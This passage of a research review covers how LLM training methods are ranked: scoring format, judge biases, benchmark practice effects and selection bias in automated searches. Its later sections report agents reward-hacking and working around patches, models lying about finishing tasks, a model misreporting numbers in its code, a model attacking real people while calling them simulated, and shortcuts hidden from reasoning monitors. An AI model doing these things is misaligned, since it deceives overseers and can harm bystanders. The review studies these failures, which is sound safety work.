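The 3B scores are so low because the models often gave their answers in the wrong format. The flexible rule mentioned earlier, which accepts an answer anywhere in the response, raises these scores and also changes the comparison between methods. (The 3B figures below come from the study's original runs and differ slightly from those above.)

| GSM8K score (%) | 3B strict | 3B flexible | 7B strict | 7B flexible |
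|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 10.7 | 62.9 | 75.8 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 18.0 | 44.3 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 16.5 | 42.9 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | – | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | – | – | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 6.9 | 40.6 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning and DPO improved the 3B model under the strict rule, but all three methods made it worse by at least 18 points under the flexible rule. At 7B, DPO ranks first and SimPO fourth of five under the flexible rule, so SimPO's rise to the top depends on the format. Supervised fine-tuning falls from first of the five at 1.5B to last at 7B under either rule. With flexible scoring at both sizes, the correlation between the 1.5B and 7B rankings is −0.3 instead of −0.9.

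Li suggests that a model trained without a frozen reference copy is freer to learn the required format, and that at 7B this matters more than reasoning ability. If so, the reversal is real but applies in fewer situations than the headline result implies. A company has good reason to prefer SimPO at 7B if its software can only read answers in one exact format, but not if its customers read the answers themselves.

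### Random seeds and twenty versions of DPO

Chance could account for some of these differences. Because of the software fault described earlier, the study effectively has one run per method at 7B. SimPO's lead over DPO under the strict rule is 26 problems, and another seed could plausibly reverse it. After repairing the fault, Li trained the 1.5B models three times with each of the five methods. KTO scored 51.3, 53.2 and 48.9. Its best run beat every IPO run, and its worst lost to two of the three DPO runs. At 3B, two DPO runs scored 16.5 and 12.4, and KTO's only run fell between them.

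Li tested the DPO family more thoroughly, training 20 versions at 1.5B (plain DPO and 19 alternatives) with five seeds each. Plain DPO averaged 49.8%. The best alternative, ORPO, averaged 53.9%, with a p-value of 0.013. If the two methods were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about 1.3% of the time. Researchers commonly call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so ORPO, judged on its own, would have counted as an improvement.

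However, ORPO was the best of 19. If none of the alternatives were any better or worse than DPO, and the 19 comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the 5% threshold is

1 − 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 62%.

The comparisons aren't fully independent, since they all use the same DPO runs, but a researcher who tries enough methods will still probably find one that appears to work. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. With 19 comparisons, the threshold is 0.05/19, or about 0.0026. ORPO fails this stricter test, and the only method that passes, SimPO, was 11.5 points worse than DPO.

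The correction makes false alarms rare but makes real improvements easier to miss. With five runs per version and a standard deviation of about two points between runs, the design would miss a true five-point improvement about half the time. Li states that it could reliably detect a one-point effect, which is far too optimistic. The result is good evidence against large gains from changing DPO's formula, but ORPO's four-point difference could be real.

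The paper also reports that 12 of the 20 versions ended training with identical error on all five seeds, which suggests the same software fault. Yet it gives every version a spread of scores, without explaining the inconsistency. If the runs were identical, the scores should have been too, so the p-values are best treated as approximate.

The settings may also have put SimPO at a disadvantage. Both DPO and SimPO used a β of 0.1, but β multiplies a total over the whole answer in DPO and an average per token in SimPO. SimPO's formula also includes a target margin of 0.5 between the preferred and rejected answers. To reach that margin with β at 0.1, the preferred answer's tokens would have to be about 150 times as likely, on average, as the rejected answer's. Fluent answers rarely differ by that much. Tuning β might have improved SimPO's results at small sizes, although SimPO came first at 7B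 with the same setting.

OXRL is also limited because it is the work of one author, who used one model family and started from models that Alibaba had already post-trained. It is strong evidence that results from small models can mislead, but weak evidence about which method is best for large ones.

### When the scorer is a judge

Changing the scorer can also reverse the ranking. Feuer and colleagues showed this in 2024 with Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 questions on which a GPT-4 judge compares each model's answers with those of an older GPT-4. They also built SOS-Bench from 19 existing tests of world knowledge, instruction following and safety. Its 152,380 questions all have known answers. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B after supervised fine-tuning on three datasets, with and without DPO as a second stage.

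| Training | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Tulu + DPO | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| UltraChat + DPO | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 | 13.8 |
| Magpie | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| Magpie + DPO | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |

Without DPO, the Tulu model beat the Magpie model on all three groups of tests, but the judge scored Magpie much higher. In every case, DPO raised the judge's score by 5 to 23 points and lowered the world knowledge score by 1 to 2 points. DPO looks like a large improvement by the judge's score, but the other tests suggest a small loss of knowledge and, for Magpie, a useful gain in safety.

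To find out what the judge was rewarding, Feuer and colleagues asked it to rate style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness, and to give an overall verdict. Averaged over four judges, a model's style score correlated at 0.999 with its overall score, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.73 for safety. This doesn't prove that style determined the verdicts, because a judge that prefers an answer for some other reason may rate its style highly too.

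Their next experiment is more convincing because it altered the answers themselves. When the researchers changed one important fact in each of the best model's answers, the judge's score fell by 13%. Rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone lowered the score by 96%, and shortening them lowered it by 63%. The comparison isn't quite fair, since one false statement in a long answer is a smaller change than a new tone throughout. GPT-4o-mini, the judge in this experiment, may also have missed some of the errors. But a benchmark that penalises sarcasm seven times as heavily as a major factual error is a poor guide to which training method makes a model more truthful.

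### What newer judges respond to

All of those judges date from 2024 or earlier, and some of the cruder biases seem to have faded since then. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 21 judges that found a negligible preference for longer answers. The paper's own experiment tested whether seven judges could tell when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. The judges kept their verdict about 95% of the time when an edit changed only the wording, but they changed it only 32% of the time when an edit changed the meaning, for instance by removing a "may".

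Human votes, the usual standard for checking judges, have a similar weakness. In the same study, a program given only the surface form of two answers predicted 67% of the human votes in MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' benchmark. A judge can therefore agree with people fairly often just by favoring the same kind of presentation.

Experts are stricter judges. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), a committee graded models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. Some answers looked like authentic legal documents, but across all the models, legal reasoning was correct less than 40% of the time. A language model's grades differed substantially from the committee's.

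Newer judges also differ in how they weigh an answer's qualities. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and detail. Even when two judges picked different winners, they agreed on 86% of the attribute comparisons, though agreement on factual accuracy was much lower, at 64%. For one pair of home-workout plans, 19 judges split 11 to 8 on which was better, but all 19 found the same plan more specific.

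Cao and colleagues then estimated how much weight each judge gave to each attribute. The weights were stable within a judge but varied between judges. Gemma-3-27B, for example, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. A training method that makes a model warmer would probably do better with that judge than with one that gives more weight to correctness, even if both judges described the answers the same way.

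Judges can differ in leniency without changing a ranking, as long as a lenient judge raises every method's score equally. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten reasoning models as judges and found that switching judges could change leniency by up to 56 percentage points. More detailed instructions lowered leniency by 29 points. Accuracy rarely changed much, and they consider judges "broadly trustworthy in aggregate". Differences in leniency are a problem when someone compares scores from two papers that used different judges.

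Small improvements are harder to detect. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) estimates that when judges grade answers from 0 to 5, a difference between models has to exceed 0.41 to 1.24 points, depending on the benchmark, to be distinguishable from noise. The median improvement in the published results it collected was 0.28. All 17 improvements reported on MT-Bench were too small for that benchmark to detect. Some of the noise comes from randomness in the judge. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that 13.6% of single verdicts changed when the same judge repeated them at a high randomness setting. Repeating each verdict and taking the majority reduces this noise, but it doesn't change which qualities the judge rewards.

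### Practice for the test

A test can also favour a model that has had more practice at that type of task. For example, a developer may include many multiple-choice questions in the training data, or choose the data that leads to the best scores on popular benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this from cheating, in which a model trains on the test questions themselves.

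They measured the effect on 56 models that had not been through post-training, using the formula

accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

Here C is the amount of computation used in training, c is the amount below which models only guess, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computation. It was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same multiple-choice or mathematics data and tested them again. The advantage fell to about half a point on both tests, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

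Two further experiments support their explanation. In the first, fine-tuning copies of the larger older models on the task data raised their scores by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' advantage. In the second, newer and older models did equally well on ARC, a science test, when the program checked which answer the model gave the highest probability. When the researchers instead listed the options and asked for a letter, the newer models led by 12 points. The questions were the same, so memorised answers can't explain the difference, which came from the newer models being better at multiple-choice tests.

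The proposed remedy is to give every model the same practice before testing it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks therefore agreed on about 88% of pairs on average, up from 76%.

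Among models without post-training, those that were better at predicting ordinary text before the extra training generally ranked higher after it. This suggests that the training revealed existing differences between models rather than overwriting them. LM-Harmony, a public leaderboard, now ranks models after this kind of training.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, applied the idea to training methods. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several versions that other researchers had trained to reason better. According to the original papers, these versions scored 27 points higher on average than the starting model. Wang and Heckel then trained every model in two further stages. The first used reinforcement learning on one question with a known answer. In the second, each model answered every test question 32 times and was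 rewarded for its most common answer, without any information about whether that answer was correct. After this training, the 27-point gap almost disappeared. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had been trained on a stronger model's answers and kept its lead.

Models did equally well on questions they had not practised on, which eases the concern about practising on the test questions. The 27-point gap uses scores from the original papers, while Wang and Heckel measured the later scores themselves in a single set-up. This weakens the comparison, because differences in testing conditions may account for part of the original gap.

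Giving every model equal practice before the test also measures something somewhat different from what a developer usually wants to know about a training method. It shows how good a model could become, but the practice may supply the skill that the method was meant to teach. When Wang and Heckel gave the starting model two rounds of reinforcement learning, it caught up with models that had already been through reinforcement learning. They reasonably infer that the earlier training had added little reasoning ability. Yet that training had made the models better at the task, which is useful to anyone who wants to use them without further training. The problem would be worse for safety. If researchers taught every model to refuse harmful requests before testing refusals, they would erase most of the difference between a method that teaches refusal and one that doesn't.

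Equal practice also takes time, and its effect depends on the practice material. In Wang and Heckel's example, supervised practice took 32 times as long as testing the model directly, and their own method took 6.6 times as long. With supervised practice, one model's score on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. Their method avoids that problem but doesn't suit programming, where the most common answer is a poor guide to the correct one. Erkan, at the AI company Aleph Alpha, describes a lighter alternative that trains only ten vectors placed in front of each question. This takes about a minute and a half for a 7B model. Because it leaves the model's weights unchanged, it should also erase less of what a training method did.

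Supporters of equal practice also expect it to improve developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives*, a game-theoretic paper from 2026, proves that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no developer can gain if only it changes strategy. Under mild conditions, tuning models equally before the test creates exactly one equilibrium, in which models are ranked by their underlying quality. However, some companies don't easily allow outsiders to fine-tune their models, so leaderboards can't tune every model equally.

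### A ranking within a stated scope

People who rely on automated rankings can accept most of this evidence, but they reply that a ranking doesn't have to hold everywhere. A company that plans to train a 7B model to solve school mathematics problems in a fixed format needs a comparison under exactly those conditions, even if another method wins at 1.5B. AlpacaFarm's correlation of 0.98 was likewise a result for one base model and simple requests.

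Some of the critics' own work supports this reply. Li advises developers to test methods at the size they intend to use, which assumes that such a test is informative. Zhang and colleagues still recommend testing models directly to see whether they are ready for use. In *CoEval*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) found that three models led across four specialised domains and concluded that each application needs its own ranking.

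It is hard to decide how narrow the scope has to be. "Mathematics" is too broad, since Zhang and colleagues found that, without equal practice, the rankings on their two mathematics benchmarks had a Kendall's tau of only 0.55. They add that no benchmark matches a real application perfectly, so some generalisation is unavoidable.

Training time is a further obstacle, because researchers test methods on small models to avoid training large ones. In OXRL, one run of supervised fine-tuning took 14 minutes at 1.5B parameters and about five and a half hours at 7B. An automated search over hundreds of methods is feasible at 1.5B but often not at 7B.

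Anthropic's automated researchers worked on small models for this reason, and their best methods still helped models up to 4.7 times larger. OXRL's step from 1.5B to 7B is about the same size. Under strict scoring, all five methods that Li tested at both sizes beat the starting model at each size, even though their ranking almost reversed. The 3B results show that even this improvement isn't guaranteed. Searching on small models may therefore be a reasonable way to find several methods worth trying on a large one, but the developer would have to compare them again at full size to know which is best.

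## Whether scores stay valid when methods are selected to raise them

A score is harder to trust once it has been used to choose between methods. An automated search tries hundreds of training methods and keeps the ones that score highest. A method can score high because it is better, because it got lucky, or because it exploits a flaw in the test. Supporters of automated ranking expect further tests to eliminate methods that scored high for the last two reasons. Critics doubt this, because a search good enough to find new methods may also find flaws the test designers didn't anticipate.

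### How luck inflates the best score

Suppose a laboratory tries 100 equally good training methods, each with a true score of 50 points. The test is noisy, so the measured scores spread around 50 with a standard deviation of two points. About two thirds of the methods will score between 48 and 52, but the highest will score about 55 on average. The extra five points come from luck, not cheating. An estimate picked for being high tends to be too high, which statisticians call selection bias.

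In practice, some methods are better than others. In the last two columns of the table, true quality is therefore also assumed to vary between methods, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of two points.

| Methods tried | Top score if all are equally good | Top score if quality varies | True quality of that winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53.1 | 54.4 | 52.2 |
| 100 | 55.0 | 57.1 | 53.5 |
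| 1,000 | 56.5 | 59.2 | 54.6 |

If quality and noise both follow a bell curve, the share of the winner's lead that is real is, on average,

V / (V + N),

where V is the variance of true quality (its standard deviation squared) and N is the variance of the noise. Here the share is 4/(4 + 4), or half. So the search isn't useless. The winner among 100 methods is about 3.5 points better than a typical method, which may be well worth having. But its score suggests an advantage of seven points, and trying more methods widens the gap between the two figures.

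A fresh test corrects the estimate if the laboratory repeats the part of the experiment where luck raised the score. New questions are enough if the luck was in the choice of test questions. But if the training run went well by chance, for instance because of a fortunate random seed, the same trained model will do well on new questions too, and the laboratory will discover the luck only by training again with other seeds. This matters more for training methods than for finished models, since a company can sell a model that turned out well by chance but can't count on the same method working next time.

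### Nine agents and a weak teacher

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic study published in April 2026, shows how a search can produce both a large improvement and a score that is hard to interpret. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents study how well a strong model can learn from a weak one. This stands in for a problem people may someday face, that of supervising models more capable than themselves.

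The weak teacher, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, has half a billion parameters, and the student, Qwen3-4B-Base, has four billion. In the main task, the teacher predicted which of two chat answers people would prefer, and its labels were often wrong. The agents had to find a way to train the student on these labels that made it more accurate than the teacher.

The researchers measured success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

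PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

Each term is an accuracy on test questions, and the ceiling is the student's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher's accuracy is 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student with 75% accuracy has a PGR of 0.75. A student that matches its teacher has a PGR of 0, and a worse one has a negative PGR. The headroom measure in Anthropic's August study has the same form, but its upper limit was a perfect score rather than an accuracy the student can reach.

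Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23 on the chat data. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days and reached 0.97. This took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Each agent had its own workspace and a deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data, and all nine shared findings and code. In a separate run without assigned directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human score.

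The comparison between people and agents was uneven. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total, and they tuned existing methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also ask for a score as often as they liked. The researchers had removed the correct labels from the agents' workspaces, but unlimited scoring let agents recover some of them. It also let agents use the held-out test to choose between versions, and Wen and colleagues concede that "essentially our test set is a validation set". In the extreme case, an agent trained many models that differed only in their random seed, kept the best, and used it to train the next generation, so some of the 0.97 score may be luck.

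Luck is unlikely to explain most of it, though. The researchers tested two of the agents' best methods from the chat data on judging whether mathematics solutions and computer programs were correct. They could retune the settings but not change the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The code result was still twice the human baseline. A method that had won by luck alone would probably have dropped to an ordinary score on both. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's guesses before any training, which were much less accurate for code.

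Wen and colleagues then tried one idea on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, using Anthropic's training infrastructure. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, and combines this with the strong model's own leaning towards either answer. On a dataset of preferences about helpfulness, the gain was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The production model's leanings were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect they measured these leanings badly, because they only asked the model to answer A or B, without letting it reason first.

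This was a single test of one method, and it is not entirely clear how well that method had scored earlier. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but the technical account describes one that scored 0.78 on the chat data. If the technical account is right, nobody has yet reported trying the 0.97 method on a production model. The result still shows that a high score on small models and one dataset is a poor predictor of the gain elsewhere.

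### Shortcuts that pass a second test

The agents also reward-hacked in ways none of the researchers had predicted. Some found accidental patterns in the data that pointed to the right answers, so they no longer needed the teacher's labels or the student's abilities. Others exploited the scoring system or got correct answers by a route the task was supposed to exclude. When the researchers patched the environment, the agents found ways around the patches. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified such entries, and concludes that people will have to inspect automated researchers' methods as well as their results.

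Wen and colleagues found that limiting how often the agents could ask for a score suppressed the hacks only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents used their submissions more carefully and the same hacks appeared.

In the mathematics and code tasks, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on out-of-distribution tests, whose questions differ systematically from the training questions. This is the most important finding for automated ranking. Researchers have long used such tests to expose shortcuts. For example, a program that recognises cows by the grass behind them will fail on a photograph of a cow on a beach.

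The out-of-distribution code problems were harder than the training problems, but they came from the same collection, so accidental patterns in one set could easily be present in the other. Similarly, a pupil who notices that the longest option is usually right on one teacher's multiple-choice exams will also do well on that teacher's harder exams, so a high score on those doesn't show that the pupil knows the subject.

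A good result on a held-out test is therefore limited evidence. It rules out memorised questions and most luck, but a method that relies on a shortcut can still score well if the same people built the held-out test and the test used for selection in the same way. Anthropic's August study was open to this problem in its tests of power seeking and privacy, although its simulated audits provided a very different second check. Wen and colleagues recommend testing on entirely new datasets, where a shortcut would work only if the new data happened to allow it too.

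### Where people cannot check the result

In the weak-to-strong study, correct labels existed, so the researchers could eventually find out which methods worked. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that automated research is most dangerous where no such check is available. They believe that even agents with no intention of sabotaging research could produce a convincing case that a dangerous model is safe.

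Before deploying a new model, a developer needs alignment research to estimate how likely the model is to be scheming, which Bowkis and colleagues define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. It would be unsafe to give the model a chance to cause serious harm and watch what it does, so researchers measure substitutes, such as honesty in tests, and judge what the results imply about behaviour in real use. Bowkis and colleagues call this a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", because it has no clear criterion of success and human judgement about it is systematically flawed.

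Agents trained on flawed judgements of this kind will learn to win approval by avoiding only the mistakes that reviewers notice. The remaining mistakes may be unlike those that human researchers make, so reviewers won't know where to look, and there may be too much work for anyone to read carefully. In most sciences a later experiment would expose the error, but in alignment the first sign of it might be the behaviour of a model that is already deployed.

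Another problem is that correct findings can lead to a wrong conclusion when combined. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that a model isn't scheming, which all depend on the same theory of how models behave. To use invented numbers, suppose the chance of scheming is initially 50%, and each paper doubles the odds against it. If the papers are independent, the odds become 1,024 to 1 against scheming, and the risk is about 0.1%. If they are all right or all wrong together, they provide about as much evidence as one paper, and the risk is 33%. Copies of a single model share weights and training data, so their research is especially likely to share assumptions.

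Evidence supports some of this. The weak-to-strong agents found flaws that the task's designers had missed. Bowkis and colleagues also cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that agents misbehave on hard tasks, but not that people miss the misbehaviour. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, but their prediction is about errors that people don't catch, which are hard to count.

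A small but closer example comes from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), in which the blogger peralice runs Claude Fable 5.2 through tasks built to tempt a model into cheating. The model rarely cheated on most of them. The automated grader flagged some runs, but after skimming these, peralice thought the grader was wrong because the model's account of its work sounded innocent. A more careful reading showed that the model had misreported numbers in its code, which hid a real difference in what its solution did. This is only one anecdote, and that reading did uncover the problem, but peralice's first mistake was the kind that Bowkis and colleagues predict.

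The comparison Bowkis and colleagues make with human research remains untested. They acknowledge that human researchers also share assumptions and make mistakes that reviewers miss. Their example is the ether, a medium for light waves that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted without good evidence. They propose experiments that could settle how the two kinds of research compare. In one, a team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team tries to find them with its own agents. In another, agents continue real research projects whose outcomes are known but came too late to be in the agents' training data. Errors are plausibly harder to find in automated alignment research than in human research, but without such results nobody knows by how much.

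Supporters of automated ranking can answer, as Chen and colleagues did in defending their August study, that they propose to automate only problems that have an objective benchmark. This removes part of the danger, but somebody still has to decide whether the benchmark measures the right thing, which is itself a fuzzy task. People currently make that decision. Human researchers devised PGR, for instance, and the agents only tried to raise it. If agents design the measures too, a hidden flaw in one measure will affect every method ranked by it, and a larger search will exploit the flaw more thoroughly.

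Anthropic hopes that progress on weak-to-strong training will eventually help with this problem by letting researchers train agents that can evaluate fuzzier research. Bowkis and colleagues object to any plan of this kind because researchers would need to evaluate the agents on the fuzzy task to confirm that the training had worked. If they could do that reliably, they would have much less need for the new training method. The code results are a reason to take the objection seriously. The agents' second-best method failed when it was moved to a new task, and the researchers discovered this only because that task had correct answers.

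### Models that recognise a test

Simulated audits can test behaviour that is hard to capture with fixed-answer questions, but the model may realise it is being tested. This could change how training methods rank. Suppose method A reduces a model's rate of deception to 4% in all circumstances, while method B reduces it to 2% when the model suspects a test and leaves it at 10% otherwise. If the model suspects a test in 90% of audit conversations, its measured rate under B is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10%, or 2.8%, so B scores better than A. But when the model doesn't suspect a test, it deceives users two and a half times as often under B as under A.

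AI models now commonly suspect that they are being evaluated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on December 2, 2026, reports that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 also reported this figure in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI's accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

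The 96% figure is the share of runs in which the model considered the possibility that it was being tested. In many of those runs, it may have dismissed the idea or behaved no differently. Anthropic's audits come slightly closer to measuring the effect on behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored how strongly awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts met the threshold, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a November 2026 post by cheema, objects that these numbers don't show whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

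*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study at OpenAI, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with their decisions in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, contrary to the worry that models behave better when they think they are being tested. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was meant to measure changed the scores substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving them in opposite directions. The models with the largest gaps were the ones that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the test's purpose.

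Tests of Fable 5.2 by the blogger peralice appear to contradict this. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark that "measures agent behaviour", the model's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line had little effect on the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% to 53%). Peralice describes the work, which took a couple of days, as very tentative. The two results may also be compatible, because the added line included what the benchmark measures, and that was the information that changed behaviour in Hsu and Arnesen's experiment.

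A model can also use its suspicion that a situation is simulated as an excuse to behave badly. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. Models from other developers gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

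An audit score can therefore be too favourable or too harsh. If every method's score is off by the same amount, the ranking stays the same. But the ranking can be wrong if a training method changes how the model responds to tests, as method B did in the example above. In the Opus 4.8 search, Anthropic rejected any attempt that made the model more likely to recognise a test. This precaution doesn't cover a model that is no more suspicious of being tested than before, but whose suspicion influences its behaviour more.

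### When training hides the evidence

Many checks for cheating, including the monitor in Anthropic's August study, depend on the model's written reasoning. These checks can stop working if training changes what the model writes about its shortcuts.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but unmentioned shortcuts more than tripled, from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who ranked training runs by the shortcuts visible in the reasoning would have overestimated how much the penalty had helped. Google cites the case to explain why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

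This was a single accidental run, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other models. It is still unusually direct evidence on whether scores stay valid under selection, because Google measured both the visible behaviour and the behaviour that the visible measure missed. Researchers running automated searches can use written reasoning to discover cheating, but this result suggests that the reasoning will become less informative if they reward agents or select methods for reasoning that looks clean.

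### Safeguards with evidence behind them

Optimising several benchmarks at once makes shortcuts harder to exploit, because a shortcut has to work on all of them. Chen and colleagues found that methods tuned on only one benchmark did not generalise. Wen and colleagues, who ran their search on a single chat dataset, recommend using several domains. The benchmarks should come from different sources, because several tests with the same accidental pattern offer little more protection than one.

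Fresh held-out tests were also useful in both Anthropic studies. In the weak-to-strong study, they showed that the second-best method was harmful on code, which its score on the chat data could not have shown. But a held-out test gradually becomes less useful if a laboratory keeps using it to choose between methods, because each choice brings back some selection bias. A laboratory could avoid this by saving one test for the final winner, retraining that method with several new seeds, and reporting the result whatever it is.

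Trials at larger scale are the most expensive of these checks and the closest to what a developer wants to know. The best methods from Anthropic's August search still worked on somewhat larger models, but the idea from the weak-to-strong study gave no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4.

More benchmarks and larger models give little protection against a model that behaves differently under test, because that model may recognise the additional tests too. The most direct check is to compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. OpenAI has started to track the difference. Outside researchers can rarely make this comparison, because the records of real use usually belong to the company that developed the model.

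## The view that AI judges favour models of their own kind

Some researchers believe that AI judges predictably favour their own answers and those of models that resemble them. They have found this pattern in judges from several developers and with several scoring methods, including tests in which a program can check whether an answer is correct.

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues reported early signs that AI judges favour their own answers. They borrowed the term "self-enhancement bias" from social psychology and compared the win rates that judges gave each model with those from human raters. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself at all. Because the data were limited and the differences small, they could not determine whether the bias was real. A controlled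 experiment would have required rewriting an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, which is hard. Later researchers have mostly avoided this problem by measuring quality separately or by showing the same answer to several judges.

### Judges that share a model's mistakes

Some leaderboards exclude the judge from the ranking so that it never scores itself. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this is enough to prevent favouritism. The researchers suspected that AI judges might prefer models similar to themselves, as human recruiters tend to prefer candidates whose skills resemble their own.

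They treat two models as similar if they make the same mistakes. Simply counting how often the models agree would be misleading, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. The measure therefore subtracts the agreement expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each answer half of a set of ten-option questions correctly. If they are unrelated, both will be right on 25% of the questions and both wrong on another 25%. When both are wrong, they will choose the same wrong option a ninth of the time, which adds 2.8%. Chance agreement is then 27.8%. If the models actually agree on 60% of the questions, their similarity is (0.60 − 0.278) / (1 − 0.278), or about 0.45. A similarity of zero would mean that they agree no more than unrelated models do. The full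 measure, called CAPA, also accounts for how much probability each model gives to every option.

The researchers gave 39 models 8,707 hard questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro in two forms. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to the judges. In the open form, each model wrote a free answer, and nine judges each marked it right or wrong without seeing the solution. Judges gave higher scores to models that were more like them, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice form, where it scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

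The 0.84 correlation overstates the bias, because better models deserve higher scores and also tend to resemble capable judges more. When Goel and colleagues controlled for each model's accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and was statistically significant for all nine judges. Squaring these figures shows that similarity is associated with about 12% of the remaining variation in scores for the least affected judge and 42% for the most affected. Several of the larger judges were near the bottom of the range, so the effect may weaken as judges improve.

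Part of the explanation may be that a judge without the solution has to rely on its own knowledge, so it tends to accept wrong answers that it would have given itself. This can happen even if the judge doesn't favour a particular style, and removing the judge from the leaderboard doesn't prevent it, because other models can share the same errors. However, the study cannot prove that similarity causes the higher scores. That would require making a model less similar to the judge without changing its ability, and nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

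If shared mistakes cause this favouritism, the problem could grow as models improve. In a separate analysis of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Using a judge from an unrelated company would then protect against the bias less than one might expect.

### Favouritism where a program knows the answer

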